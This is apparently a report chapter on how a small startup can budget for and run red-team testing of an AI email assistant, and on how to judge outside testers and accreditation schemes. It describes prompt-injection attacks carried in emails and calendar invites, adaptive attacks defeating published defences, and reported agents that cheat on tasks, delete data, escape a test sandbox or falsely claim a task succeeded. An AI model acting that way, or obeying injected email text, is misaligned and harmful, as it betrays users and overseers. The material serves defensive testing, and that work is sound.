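PerceptIn's experience shows that a company can badly underestimate the cost of testing. It had planned for ordinary costs, such as a safety driver and a waterproof camera. In China, it found no detailed testing standards, so it had to devise its own tests to win approval. It spent $25,000 a month simulating real conditions at a test site, or $300,000 a year that it had not budgeted for.

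Officials in a European city asked PerceptIn for a plan covering 40 risky situations. The company budgeted 20 person-days and $10,000, but the work took 400 person-days and $200,000 because each answer from its engineers led to more questions. A startup filling in a hospital's security questionnaire could face the same problem on a smaller scale.

Wu and Liu calculate that compliance cost PerceptIn an average of $344,000 per project, more than twice the $150,000 it spent on research and development. This ratio needs care because they are the company's chief operating officer and chief executive, and they describe only one firm, which puts vehicles on public roads. They also count $500,000 spent on promotion, preparation and marketing in Japan as compliance, arguing that it helped win over the government. The overrun in Europe is better evidence because it compares the budget for a single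 defined task with the result.

The GDPR offers evidence from many more firms. Voss complains that for both the GDPR and the AI Act, the Commission counted what businesses would save from having one set of rules but not what they would spend to comply. This criticizes the GDPR forecast but doesn't show what happened to small firms afterwards.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave. The number of new apps fell by half. This suggests that a rule applying to firms of every size can reduce the number of small products on the market. But some of those apps may have left because they depended on collecting data in ways the law restricted, and others because their makers had lost interest. The study does not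 isolate the cost of compliance, let alone the cost of testing.

### A yearly budget for the email startup

The following budget covers the startup's first year of serious testing, with staff time at $800 a day, the rate used above for Ofcom's exercise. The startup's first exercise is about a fifth the size of Ofcom's because the startup has one text-only product, and its main danger is already clear.

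| Item | Assumption | Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full exercise | 30 staff days | $24,000 | Features and kinds of harm |
| Fraud specialist | 40 hours at $100 | $4,000 | Kinds of harm |
| Computing | 2,000 attack attempts at $1.50 | $3,000 | Number and length of attacks |
| Outside test | 10 days at $1,500 | $15,000 | Customers' demands |
| Repairs | 20 staff days | $16,000 | Faults found |
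| Retests after model updates | 4 rounds of 3 staff days | $9,600 | Number of updates |
| **Total** | | **$71,600** | |

The 2,000 attempts come from trying 50 attacks eight times each in the first exercise and in each of the four retests. At the *AIRTBench* averages, they could cost from $260 to $13,400. Eight tries will catch an attack that works half the time but will usually miss one that works 1% of the time, so the startup should save longer runs for the attacks that would do the most damage.

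The total is 3.6% of revenue. Only $22,000 of that goes to outsiders. The rest is 62 days of staff time, which may never appear in the accounts as a testing cost but delays what those people would otherwise have built. If two new customers sign six months late because they are waiting for the results, the startup loses another $10,000 in revenue.

Customers' demands could change the budget more than anything else. If one customer insisted on an outside test every three months, as the AIUC-1 standard requires, four tests at the same price would bring the total to $116,600, or 5.8% of revenue. If all 200 customers were design studios that made no such demands, the startup could drop the outside test and save $15,000, though the malicious emails would be just as dangerous. The budget excludes the bank's SOC 2 report and the hospital's ordinary penetration test because those customers would probably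 ask for them even if the product didn't use AI.

If the startup grew to $20 million in revenue with the same product, the same tests would cost less than 0.4% of that revenue. Testing is therefore hardest to afford near the beginning, when the firm has few customers but its assistant can already read all their mail.

### Whether falling AI prices will shrink the bill

Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of using AI to reach a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a hard science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

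If the startup's computing bill fell 13-fold and nothing else changed, it would drop from $3,000 to about $230, saving less than 4% of the whole budget. The saving might be smaller, because Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level. Two years later, they fall nearer fivefold a year. Their benchmarks cover maths, science and games, and they call such tests an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

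Tests are getting longer. A chatbot test can be a single question and answer, but an agent test may take dozens of steps, each of which costs money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers have cut the computing needed for some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction was a factor of 2 to 3.5. Running one agent through a set of airline customer-service tasks cost from $0.31 to $180, depending on the model and the software around it.

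Testing agents also requires more repetition. In one test that Hugging Face describes, an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running a $40,000 comparison of agents eight times would cost about $320,000. These tests measure ability rather than safety, but a red team measuring how reliably an assistant resists an attack also has to repeat its tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the total cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen even as the price of a given level of performance fell.

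Attackers benefit from lower prices too. In a 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier pointed out that abilities that are expensive to evaluate today will soon be cheap enough for many people to use. If a fraudster can afford ten times as many attempts on the email assistant next year, the startup will need to run more too, and may spend much of what it saved.

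The startup would save far more if AI took over the staff work, which makes up almost 70% of its budget. Dawson and colleagues found that models took minutes to solve puzzles that took people hours or days. Their figures probably exaggerate the gap, since the average human time for one puzzle was over 2,400 hours, more than a working year, which must include time when nobody was working on it. The puzzles also had right answers that a computer could check. The startup's staff have to decide which emails a customer would want the assistant to act on, then change the product without breaking it for the other 199 customers.

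## Testing in-house on a small budget

The email startup has set aside 30 staff days for its first full exercise, and none of its 12 staff is a safety specialist. They might divide the time like this:

| Step | Staff days | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List what the assistant can read and do | 2 | A one-page inventory |
| Rank the possible harms | 2 | The ten worst, in order |
| Compare base models | 4 | A choice between two or three |
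| Run automated attacks | 8 | A success rate for each kind of attack |
| Have people probe the worst cases | 8 | Attacks that the software missed |
| Analyse and write up | 6 | A list of faults to fix |

Repairs and retests follow, and the startup has budgeted for them separately.

### Listing what the assistant can reach and ranking the harms

The staff begin by listing everything the assistant can read and do. It reads incoming mail, attachments, old mail and the calendar, and it can draft, send, archive and delete. They note who can write in each place it reads. Anyone can put text in an inbox, and strangers can also put text in the calendar by sending an invitation. The staff should worry most about places where a stranger can write something and the assistant can then act on it, as in the Superhuman leak.

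Majumdar and colleagues recommend also writing down what the system must never do, because this often reveals assumptions that nobody had stated. An engineer might propose that the assistant never write to a new address without the user's approval, then learn from the sales staff that customers bought the assistant to answer new enquiries automatically. Majumdar and colleagues also warn that most AI experts overlook threats from insiders and that most testing is in English. The startup has 20 German customers, so it should write some of its attacks in German.

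The staff rank the harms by how bad each would be, how many people it would reach and whether anyone could undo it. Nobody can take back a leaked legal email, so it ranks above a clumsy draft that the user will see and correct. Harms that the user would not notice also belong near the top. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A malicious marketing email causes the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

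Some harms involve no attacker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI model labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and many come from sites for programmers, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an email assistant will fail. The reports are still a good source of test ideas. For example, the startup could ask its assistant to tidy an inbox and see whether it deletes anything.

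### Choosing the base model

A founder usually chooses a base model for its price, speed and quality, but the choice also has a large effect on how safe the product will be. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models perform on 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

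Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The test has only 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant, so chance could explain a gap of a few points between two models, but not the gap between the best and the worst. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

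The email startup should look first at prompt injection, where models rank differently than they do on cheating. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon had a 2.3% chance of giving way at least once in 15 different attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, that would be about 0.16% per attack for Argon and 17% for Nemotron. Yet Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, so a founder who read only the cheating scores might pass over the models that best resist malicious emails.

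Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, so a second source is useful. One is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests some models before release. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this model attempted unauthorised cyberattacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Switching to a newer model can therefore make a product less safe in some respects.

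A product inherits its base model's behavior, such as how readily the model refuses a request or follows instructions hidden in an email, but only roughly, because settings and filters also affect the results. When Dziemian and colleagues tried a set of proven attacks on the model Kimi K2, 35% worked with its reasoning mode off and 30% with it on. AISI switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber filters to see what the model itself would attempt, so its results describe the model without that protection. A startup that runs an open model on its own computers has no filters unless it adds them. Training the model further may also weaken its refusals, even when the new training material is harmless.

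The provider's testing doesn't cover the parts that the startup added. The provider never tested whether this assistant, with these instructions and permissions, would forward the payroll to a stranger. Ofcom notes that firms building on other companies' models often retest them, and that this is particularly important when the developer keeps its full results private. The startup can use public scores to narrow its choice to two or three models, then run the same 50 attacks on each inside its own product.

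### Running automated attacks

Five open-source tools can do much of the attacking. They are free, apart from the fees for the models they use.

| Tool | Who is behind it now | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garak | Nvidia | Scans a model with a library of known attacks and reports how often each kind works | New attacks, and most faults in the software around the model |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Gives programmers parts for building attacks, including ones that reword a prompt or unfold over several messages | Whatever the programmer does not think to build |
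| Promptfoo | OpenAI, which agreed to buy it in March 2026 | Writes attacks to suit a description of the product, and can rerun them whenever the code changes | Dangers that the description leaves out |
| Inspect | The UK government, which launched it in 2024 | Runs and scores tests that the user writes or downloads | Harms for which the user has no test |
| Petri | Meridian Labs; Anthropic released it in 2025 | Has one model play the user and simulate the tools, while another judges how the tested model behaves | Faults in the real product's code |

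Promptfoo is probably the easiest tool for the email startup to start with, because it can attack the finished assistant. Petri suits long tasks with many steps. AISI used it to simulate every action in its cyberattack tests, so no real system was harmed. The startup could simulate an inbox in the same way, but this would not reveal faults in how the real product checks permissions.

It therefore also needs to attack a copy of the product, filled with made-up emails and cut off from outside addresses. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their offline environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a real company. An email assistant is much less likely to do that, but sending a test message to a real customer would still be embarrassing.

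Three of these tools belong to companies that also make AI models, so a startup could be testing a company's model with that company's own tool. Anyone can inspect the code for favouritism, but a 12-person firm will find it easier to run a second tool and compare the results.

The model that judges the attacks can also make mistakes. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, but still warns that its tool may have missed others. The startup's staff should read every attack the judge counted as a success, plus 50 chosen at random from those it counted as failures.

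If a coding agent writes or runs the tests, someone has to check its work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests.

### Having people probe the worst cases

People still find attacks that automated tools miss. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared an automated search with human attackers on a selection of defended systems. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the people collectively succeeded in all of them. More than 500 people took part, through a competition, so a few employees are unlikely to do as well.

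The startup could have four people spend two days each on the harms at the top of its list. Two might be engineers and two might be sales or customer support staff, who know what a believable email from a supplier looks like. Each tester records the exact text of every attempt, the model version, the settings and what the assistant did. They should combine techniques, because Ofcom reports that models that withstand one kind of attack often fail against several at once.

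The engineers should tell the other testers how the defences work, because a real attacker may work out the same details by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues recommend that people who build a defence spend time trying to break it, since they are often in the best position to find its weaknesses.

Testers also need to repeat attacks written by hand. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

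### How much a clean run proves

Suppose the staff choose 300 ordinary requests at random from the kind of work customers give the assistant, and none of them goes wrong. The true failure rate might still be above zero. If the assistant fails on each request with probability *p*, and the requests are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

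(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The true failure rate is therefore below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or 1% for 300 clean trials.

If each of the startup's 200 customers makes 500 requests a month, the assistant handles 100,000. A 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a month, and the clean test can't rule that out. With 3,000 clean trials, the plausible maximum falls to 100 failures a month. Lowering it to one would take 300,000 clean trials, which would cost $450,000 at the budgeted $1.50 per attempt. For actions that could cause the most serious harm, it makes more sense to require the user's approval before the assistant can take them.

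A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the true failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If the judge detects only 80% of failures, the limit is 1.25% even when it records none in 300 trials.

The rule also works only if the trials are independent. The startup's first exercise consists of 400 automated attempts, eight at each of 50 attacks. If each attack either always works or never works, the repeats add no information, so the startup has run only 50 independent trials and the limit is 6% rather than 0.75%. Because the staff picked the 50 attacks themselves, even the 6% limit applies only to the kinds of attack they thought of.

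### Why the rule fails against an attacker who adapts

The 3/*n* rule works for requests that arrive more or less at random, but attackers choose what to send. Suppose one in every 10,000 malicious emails would fool the assistant. A test of 300 random malicious emails has a 97% chance of finding nothing. An attacker who keeps trying until an email works can then send that email to all 200 customers, and it may work on most of them.

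Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the developers had reported that almost no attacks got through. In the new tests, a program or a person wrote attacks, saw how close each came to succeeding, then kept the best ones and changed them. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

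Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on the user's own request. As few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks got past them, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Filters that scan for malicious text did little better. The search beat three of the four more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. A good score against a fixed list of attacks, such as the library in Garak, is therefore weak evidence of safety.

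These attackers had plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests they could see how confident the filter was that each message was malicious. An ordinary fraudster might lack these advantages, so the results are a better guide to whether a defence can fail than to how soon it will.

Public competitions give a better idea of what large numbers of people can do. Gray Swan (2025) ran one with AISI in March and April 2025, in which people tried to make 22 models carry out 44 kinds of harmful action. About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The Decoder reports that nearly 2,000 people took part and that every system failed some of the time.

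The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe tested only prompt injection. In most scenarios, the attack had to not only make the agent do something harmful but also keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. Over three weeks, 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models still vary widely, with success rates from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt in a Gray Swan competition in November 2026.

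In the prompt-injection competition, successes against every model rose roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. If each attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 600 attempts. A stranger writing to one of the startup's customers would probably have lower odds, because the contestants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, while the stranger would have to guess both.

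Attackers can also develop attacks on one model and use them against another. The 44 attacks in the study's test set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Fewer of the attacks already in circulation will therefore work on a resistant base model, which is another reason to choose one.

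The prompt-injection competition now runs every few months. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, also describes a new three-week contest with large prizes. The new contest targets agents in software that companies ship, which is closer to the email startup's situation than a test of a model alone.

The startup can tell customers how many people attacked the assistant, for how long, what they knew about its defences and what they found, but it should not claim that malicious emails succeed less than 1% of the time, however many trials it has run without a successful attack.

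### Fixing, retesting and repeating

Majumdar and colleagues advise tracking each fault, ranking it by risk, fixing it, and checking that the fix hasn't caused new problems. They argue that red-teaming without these steps is only for show.

The most reliable fixes follow David C's advice to limit what the assistant can do. The startup could let it read a stranger's email or send mail without approval, but not both in the same task. Customers who want automatic answers to new enquiries would lose some of that feature, though the assistant could still send a fixed reply containing no private information. Filters are worth adding as a second layer. Nasr and colleagues bypassed every filter they tried but still consider them useful against unsophisticated attackers.

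To retest a fix, the staff repeat the original attack several times, and then someone who knows about the fix tries to get around it. They also run a set of ordinary requests, because an assistant could pass the attack tests by refusing useful work, such as opening invoices.

The startup should retest whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the filters or what the assistant can access. Running a small fixed set of tests every week would also catch some of the changes its provider makes. For the time between rounds, Ofcom suggests letting users report problems and checking a random sample of live answers, which it calls one of the simplest and least rigorous methods. For an email assistant, checking answers would mean reading customers' mail, so the startup would need their permission first.

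### Tests to leave to specialists

Some tests are unsafe or illegal for a small firm to attempt alone. Ofcom concludes that firms in Britain cannot test directly for child sexual abuse material without risking prosecution. A startup with an image generator could take legal advice, then disconnect the generator and test whether its filter recognises forbidden requests.

Firms can test for content about suicide or eating disorders, but the work can distress testers. Ofcom's fictional company brings in an outside expert on eating disorders, trains its team beforehand and uses software to screen some of what the team would otherwise read.

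Small firms should not test on their own whether their product could help someone make a biological weapon. Staff without the right training cannot tell a dangerous answer from a confident but wrong one. If the product does give dangerous instructions, the staff will then have them. The model's provider may also close the firm's account for asking. Ofcom recommends outside specialists for harms of this kind.

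The email startup can rely mostly on other people's tests here. Gray Swan found that a single jailbreak attempt got past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards 2.9% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2% of the time. The startup can consider such figures when choosing a model and keep the provider's filters on. A startup that trains an open model on biology papers cannot rely on tests of the original model, because the training may have changed both the information the model can provide and the requests it refuses. It needs a specialist to test the new model before release.

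## Checking whether an outside tester is competent

The email startup has budgeted $15,000 for an outside test, partly because its staff are not expert testers. Their lack of expertise also makes it hard for them to judge whether a tester is competent. Even the finished report may not help, because a report that lists no faults could mean that the assistant is sound or that the tester searched badly. Economists call this kind of service a credence good, because the buyer has to take its quality on trust even after paying for it.

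### How poor testers undercut good ones

Suppose a thorough test costs the tester $12,000 and is worth $20,000 to the startup. A poor tester spends $500 running a free scanning tool for an afternoon, and the result is worth $2,000. Both deliver a 30-page report. A founder who cannot tell the testers apart, and guesses that half of them are thorough, should pay no more than the average value, which is $11,000. Thorough testers would lose money at that price, so they stop bidding. Once the founder realises that only poor testers are left, the most they should pay falls to $2,000. George Akerlof described this process in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars as the example.

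Real markets rarely collapse so completely, because testers have reputations to protect. But those reputations form slowly, because years may pass before anyone exploits a fault the tester missed, and by then the tester can say that the product has changed.

Some founders make the problem worse because they care more about getting a report than about having a good test. If a bank will sign once it sees a report, the startup can close the sale sooner with a quick scan that finds nothing than with a thorough test that finds six faults. The poor report then misleads the bank rather than the startup.

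One remedy is for a qualified body to judge testers on buyers' behalf. Several schemes offer this or soon will, but they check very different things.

### What the accreditation schemes examine

For the email startup, the most relevant scheme is probably the Security Testing of AI accreditation from CREST, a non-profit that sets standards for cybersecurity firms. CREST's assessors examine a firm's expertise, staff, methods, tools and quality controls, and the evidence behind its conclusions, according to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026). The standard covers the whole product, including its instructions, data sources, memory and tools, and any other system that its output affects. A firm that can only try jailbreaks on a model in isolation should therefore fail.

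Applicants must also hold CREST's accreditation for ordinary penetration testing, or apply for both together. This suits a product like the email assistant, where a fault in the login page could leak as much mail as a prompt injection. The requirement also excludes AI specialists who do no ordinary penetration testing. Because the scheme concerns security, a firm could probably pass it without being able to judge whether a chatbot's answer would harm a teenager with an eating disorder.

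CREST launched a standard with a similar name, AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, a month earlier. It covers how firms use AI in their own testing, so holding it does not show that a tester can test an AI product.

Singapore's accreditation scheme is free for testers. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors compare the tests a firm claims to offer with guidelines such as the government's starter kit for testing AI applications. They also look at the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and the firm must commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation lasts 12 months. The foundation warns buyers that an assessment does not cover later changes to a product, or risks from connecting it to other companies' systems. The second exclusion matters for an email assistant, which connects to other companies' mail and calendar systems.

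ISO/IEC 17025 is an international standard for testing laboratories of every kind, including those that check drinking water or the strength of steel. To accredit a laboratory, a national accreditation body sends assessors to examine its staff, equipment and methods. The laboratory must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can, for instance by testing the same sample. Accreditation covers only the kinds of test listed in the laboratory's schedule, so a founder who needs prompt injection testing can check whether it is listed there. The standard fits benchmarks better than red-teaming, because good laboratories should get nearly the same result from the same sample, but two good red teams may find quite different faults.

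ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers firms that certify other companies' AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to run its AI work. It requires the certifier's auditors to understand AI and to spend enough time on each audit. These auditors check whether the startup has a procedure for testing its assistant. They may do this well without testing how the assistant itself responds to an attack, such as a malicious email.

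Governments have also begun to publish advice for testers. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published good practice for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises them to define what they are measuring before they start, consider whether the model saw the test questions in training, and compare a sample of automated scores with human judgments. No organization checks whether testers follow this advice. It also leaves out red-teaming, most of the special problems of testing agents, and how to interpret results, which are the areas where the startup most needs help. A founder can still use it to write interview questions for testers.

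### California's designation law and its register

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 will let the state designate auditors as independent verification organizations to recognize their expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors.

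Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and the criteria for designation. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency verify their claims. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess a system's risks and explain the measurements behind its assessment, has enough technical experts, and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organization for reasons such as false statements in an audit report, poor records or lapses in its own cybersecurity.

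This is a test of skill, but the agency may judge it from paperwork alone, because the act does not require it to watch an applicant test anything. The deadline applies only to the rules, so the first designations could come later.

Companies do not have to hire a designated organization, and the state does not endorse any AI system by publishing its criteria. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. An earlier draft would have required courts to presume, unless shown otherwise, that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care. That would have given startups a strong reason to seek certification, but a careless certifier could have weakened the claims of people injured by the products it certified.

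SB 813 makes some allowance for small firms. The agency must consult startups as appropriate. Where practicable, it must accept an audit done for another purpose if that audit meets the same requirements, which could save a startup from paying for a second audit.

AB 1405 is stricter about who may work but checks much less. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. To register, an auditor files the items listed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026):

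- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of its services in up to 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate

The agency publishes this information and gives the auditor a number to display in its advertising. The act sets no exam and does not require anyone to check that the operating procedure works. Registration identifies the auditor but, unlike accreditation, involves no test of its competence.

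The act requires registered auditors to be competent. They must assign people who together have the skills an audit needs, and follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist. Each report must describe the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years. But the agency can investigate an auditor only after it receives a complaint. It can then remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General.

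Most of the email startup's tests would probably fall outside AB 1405, which covers audits of internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for complying with state law. The hospital group wants its prompt-injection test because of a contract, so a tester could keep doing that work in 2029 without registering.

| Scheme | What a pass means | Main gap for the email startup | Who has passed |
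|---|---|---|---|
| CREST Security Testing of AI | The firm can test the security of whole AI products | Harms other than security faults | Opened in August 2026, when at least one member firm was still planning to apply |
| Singapore's AI tester accreditation | The firm can do the kinds of test it claims to offer | Connections to other companies' systems | Due to open in the third quarter of 2026 |
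| ISO/IEC 17025 | The laboratory can do the tests on its schedule | Open-ended red-teaming | Tens of thousands of laboratories, mostly in other fields |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifier can audit AI management systems | Attacks on the product | Certifiers rather than red teams |
| SB 813 designation | The state recognises the auditor's expertise in AI risk | No rules yet | Nobody; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
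| AB 1405 register | The auditor has filed its details and accepted certain duties | No check of skill | Nobody; register due by 1 January 2029 |

For now, a founder cannot choose from a long list of firms that have proved they can test AI products. The accreditation schemes are so new that a competent tester may have no accreditation.

### Whether the standards are ready

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations opposed California's AB 1405 as premature in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). They called the present system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits, no firm rules for auditors' conduct and too few resources for such complex work. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the Business Software Alliance had made nearly the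 same objection to an early draft and preferred impact assessments, in which a company studies the likely effects of its own system.

The Chamber also objected to a draft of SB 813 that would have created a seven-member commission to set standards. It argued that seven people could not know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. The Chamber largely won this point, as the final law has no commission and tells the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups of engineers and safety experts.

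Supporters replied that standards will not appear unless someone starts building a system that needs them. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, argued that a new field needs structure to grow. Oakland Privacy expected new auditors to enter the market even without a register but thought a register would help businesses that had never hired an auditor. The Assembly committee's staff read the industry letter as evidence for the bills. They reasoned that if audits are hard to require because nobody has settled who may do them and by what standard, the state should settle both questions.

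The industry's objection is strong against compulsory audits. If a law forced thousands of firms to buy audits while few auditors were competent, many would buy the cheapest report they could find. The objection is weaker against SB 813, which doesn't require anyone to buy an audit. It still has some force against AB 1405, because the ban on unregistered auditors starts in 2029 whether or not good standards exist by then. The trade groups also have reason to consider what later laws might require, since MLex (2026) describes these two as a first step towards future auditing requirements.

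### What is known about Delve

A customer can also be wrong about who is doing the checking. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous customer, writing as DeepDelver, accused Delve of faking compliance for hundreds of clients.

The two sides agree that Delve gave customers ready-written material, that separate audit firms issued the final reports, and that the startup accelerator Y Combinator has dropped Delve from its directory. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Selin Kocalar, one of the founders, described the removal as "parting ways".

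The remaining claims are allegations. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, claims that the platform offered customers minutes of board meetings that never took place, that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions, and that firms in India approved those conclusions through American shell companies. Corporate Compliance Insights also reports a claim, based on a leaked spreadsheet, that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

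Delve denies wrongdoing. "We have never signed an audit report," it wrote in a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance, adding that independent auditors review the evidence and make the final decision. It also describes the supposedly faked evidence as standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The founders blame a cyberattack and a smear campaign that used fabricated claims and selected screenshots. Accorp, one of the audit firms named in the accusations, denies any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate. No court had ruled on the dispute when The Tech published its article on 9 April.

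Similar wording would prove little by itself, because customers who use the same templates will produce similar documents. Identical test results would be much harder to explain, because real companies differ in details such as which laptops lack encryption. A buyer should therefore check the report for findings that could only apply to the company tested.

If Delve's defence is right and the audit firms were responsible for everything that mattered, customers needed to judge those firms, and Delve's speed and famous clients were poor evidence of the auditors' skill. Only licensed accountants may issue SOC 2 reports, so a formal qualification was already required. Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the SOC 2 market is weak whether or not every allegation is true, because oversight has not kept up with the demand for fast, cheap reports.

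The price in DeepDelver's account of the sale was also a warning sign that any buyer could have checked. Delve reportedly first asked for $15,000, then dropped to $6,000 when the customer mentioned a competitor, and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the penetration test, the testers would have earned $30 an hour, less than a third of what OpenAI paid its outside experts. The customer signed anyway. It later adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, which suggests that it too wanted the report more than the work behind it.

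### Bias audits in New York City

Researchers know more about outside audits under New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion have had to get an independent auditor to check it for race and sex bias every year, and to publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the software passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. Auditors must be impartial, but they don't need a licence, an exam or a minimum amount of experience.

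In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only software that plays a large part in the decision, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider cannot tell whether the other employers were exempt or ignored the law.

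For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, who disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed from employers and software sellers. This study is the most directly relevant to competence, but it is based on interviewees' views, not on tests of auditors' work.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They also made test calls about the law to the city's helpline, which misdirected 75% of them. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years.

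California's register could have the same weakness, because investigations under AB 1405 also begin with a complaint. A company that passes a careless audit has little reason to complain, and the people the company puts at risk may never see the report. The register would work better if the agency also used its rulemaking power to require a check of a random sample of audits each year.

### A checklist for the email startup

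The startup can do most of these checks in an afternoon, before it signs a contract:

1. Look up any accreditation on the accrediting body's own website. Check that it is current and that its scope includes testing AI products for prompt injection.
2. Ask who will do the work, and what faults those people have found in products that take actions, such as sending mail. A firm may win the contract with its best tester and send a beginner.
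3. Ask for a past report with the client's details removed. It should record how many times the tester tried each attack, what failed, and what the tester did not examine.
4. Ask how the tester checks its automated scores. People should read a sample of them, as in the startup's own tests.
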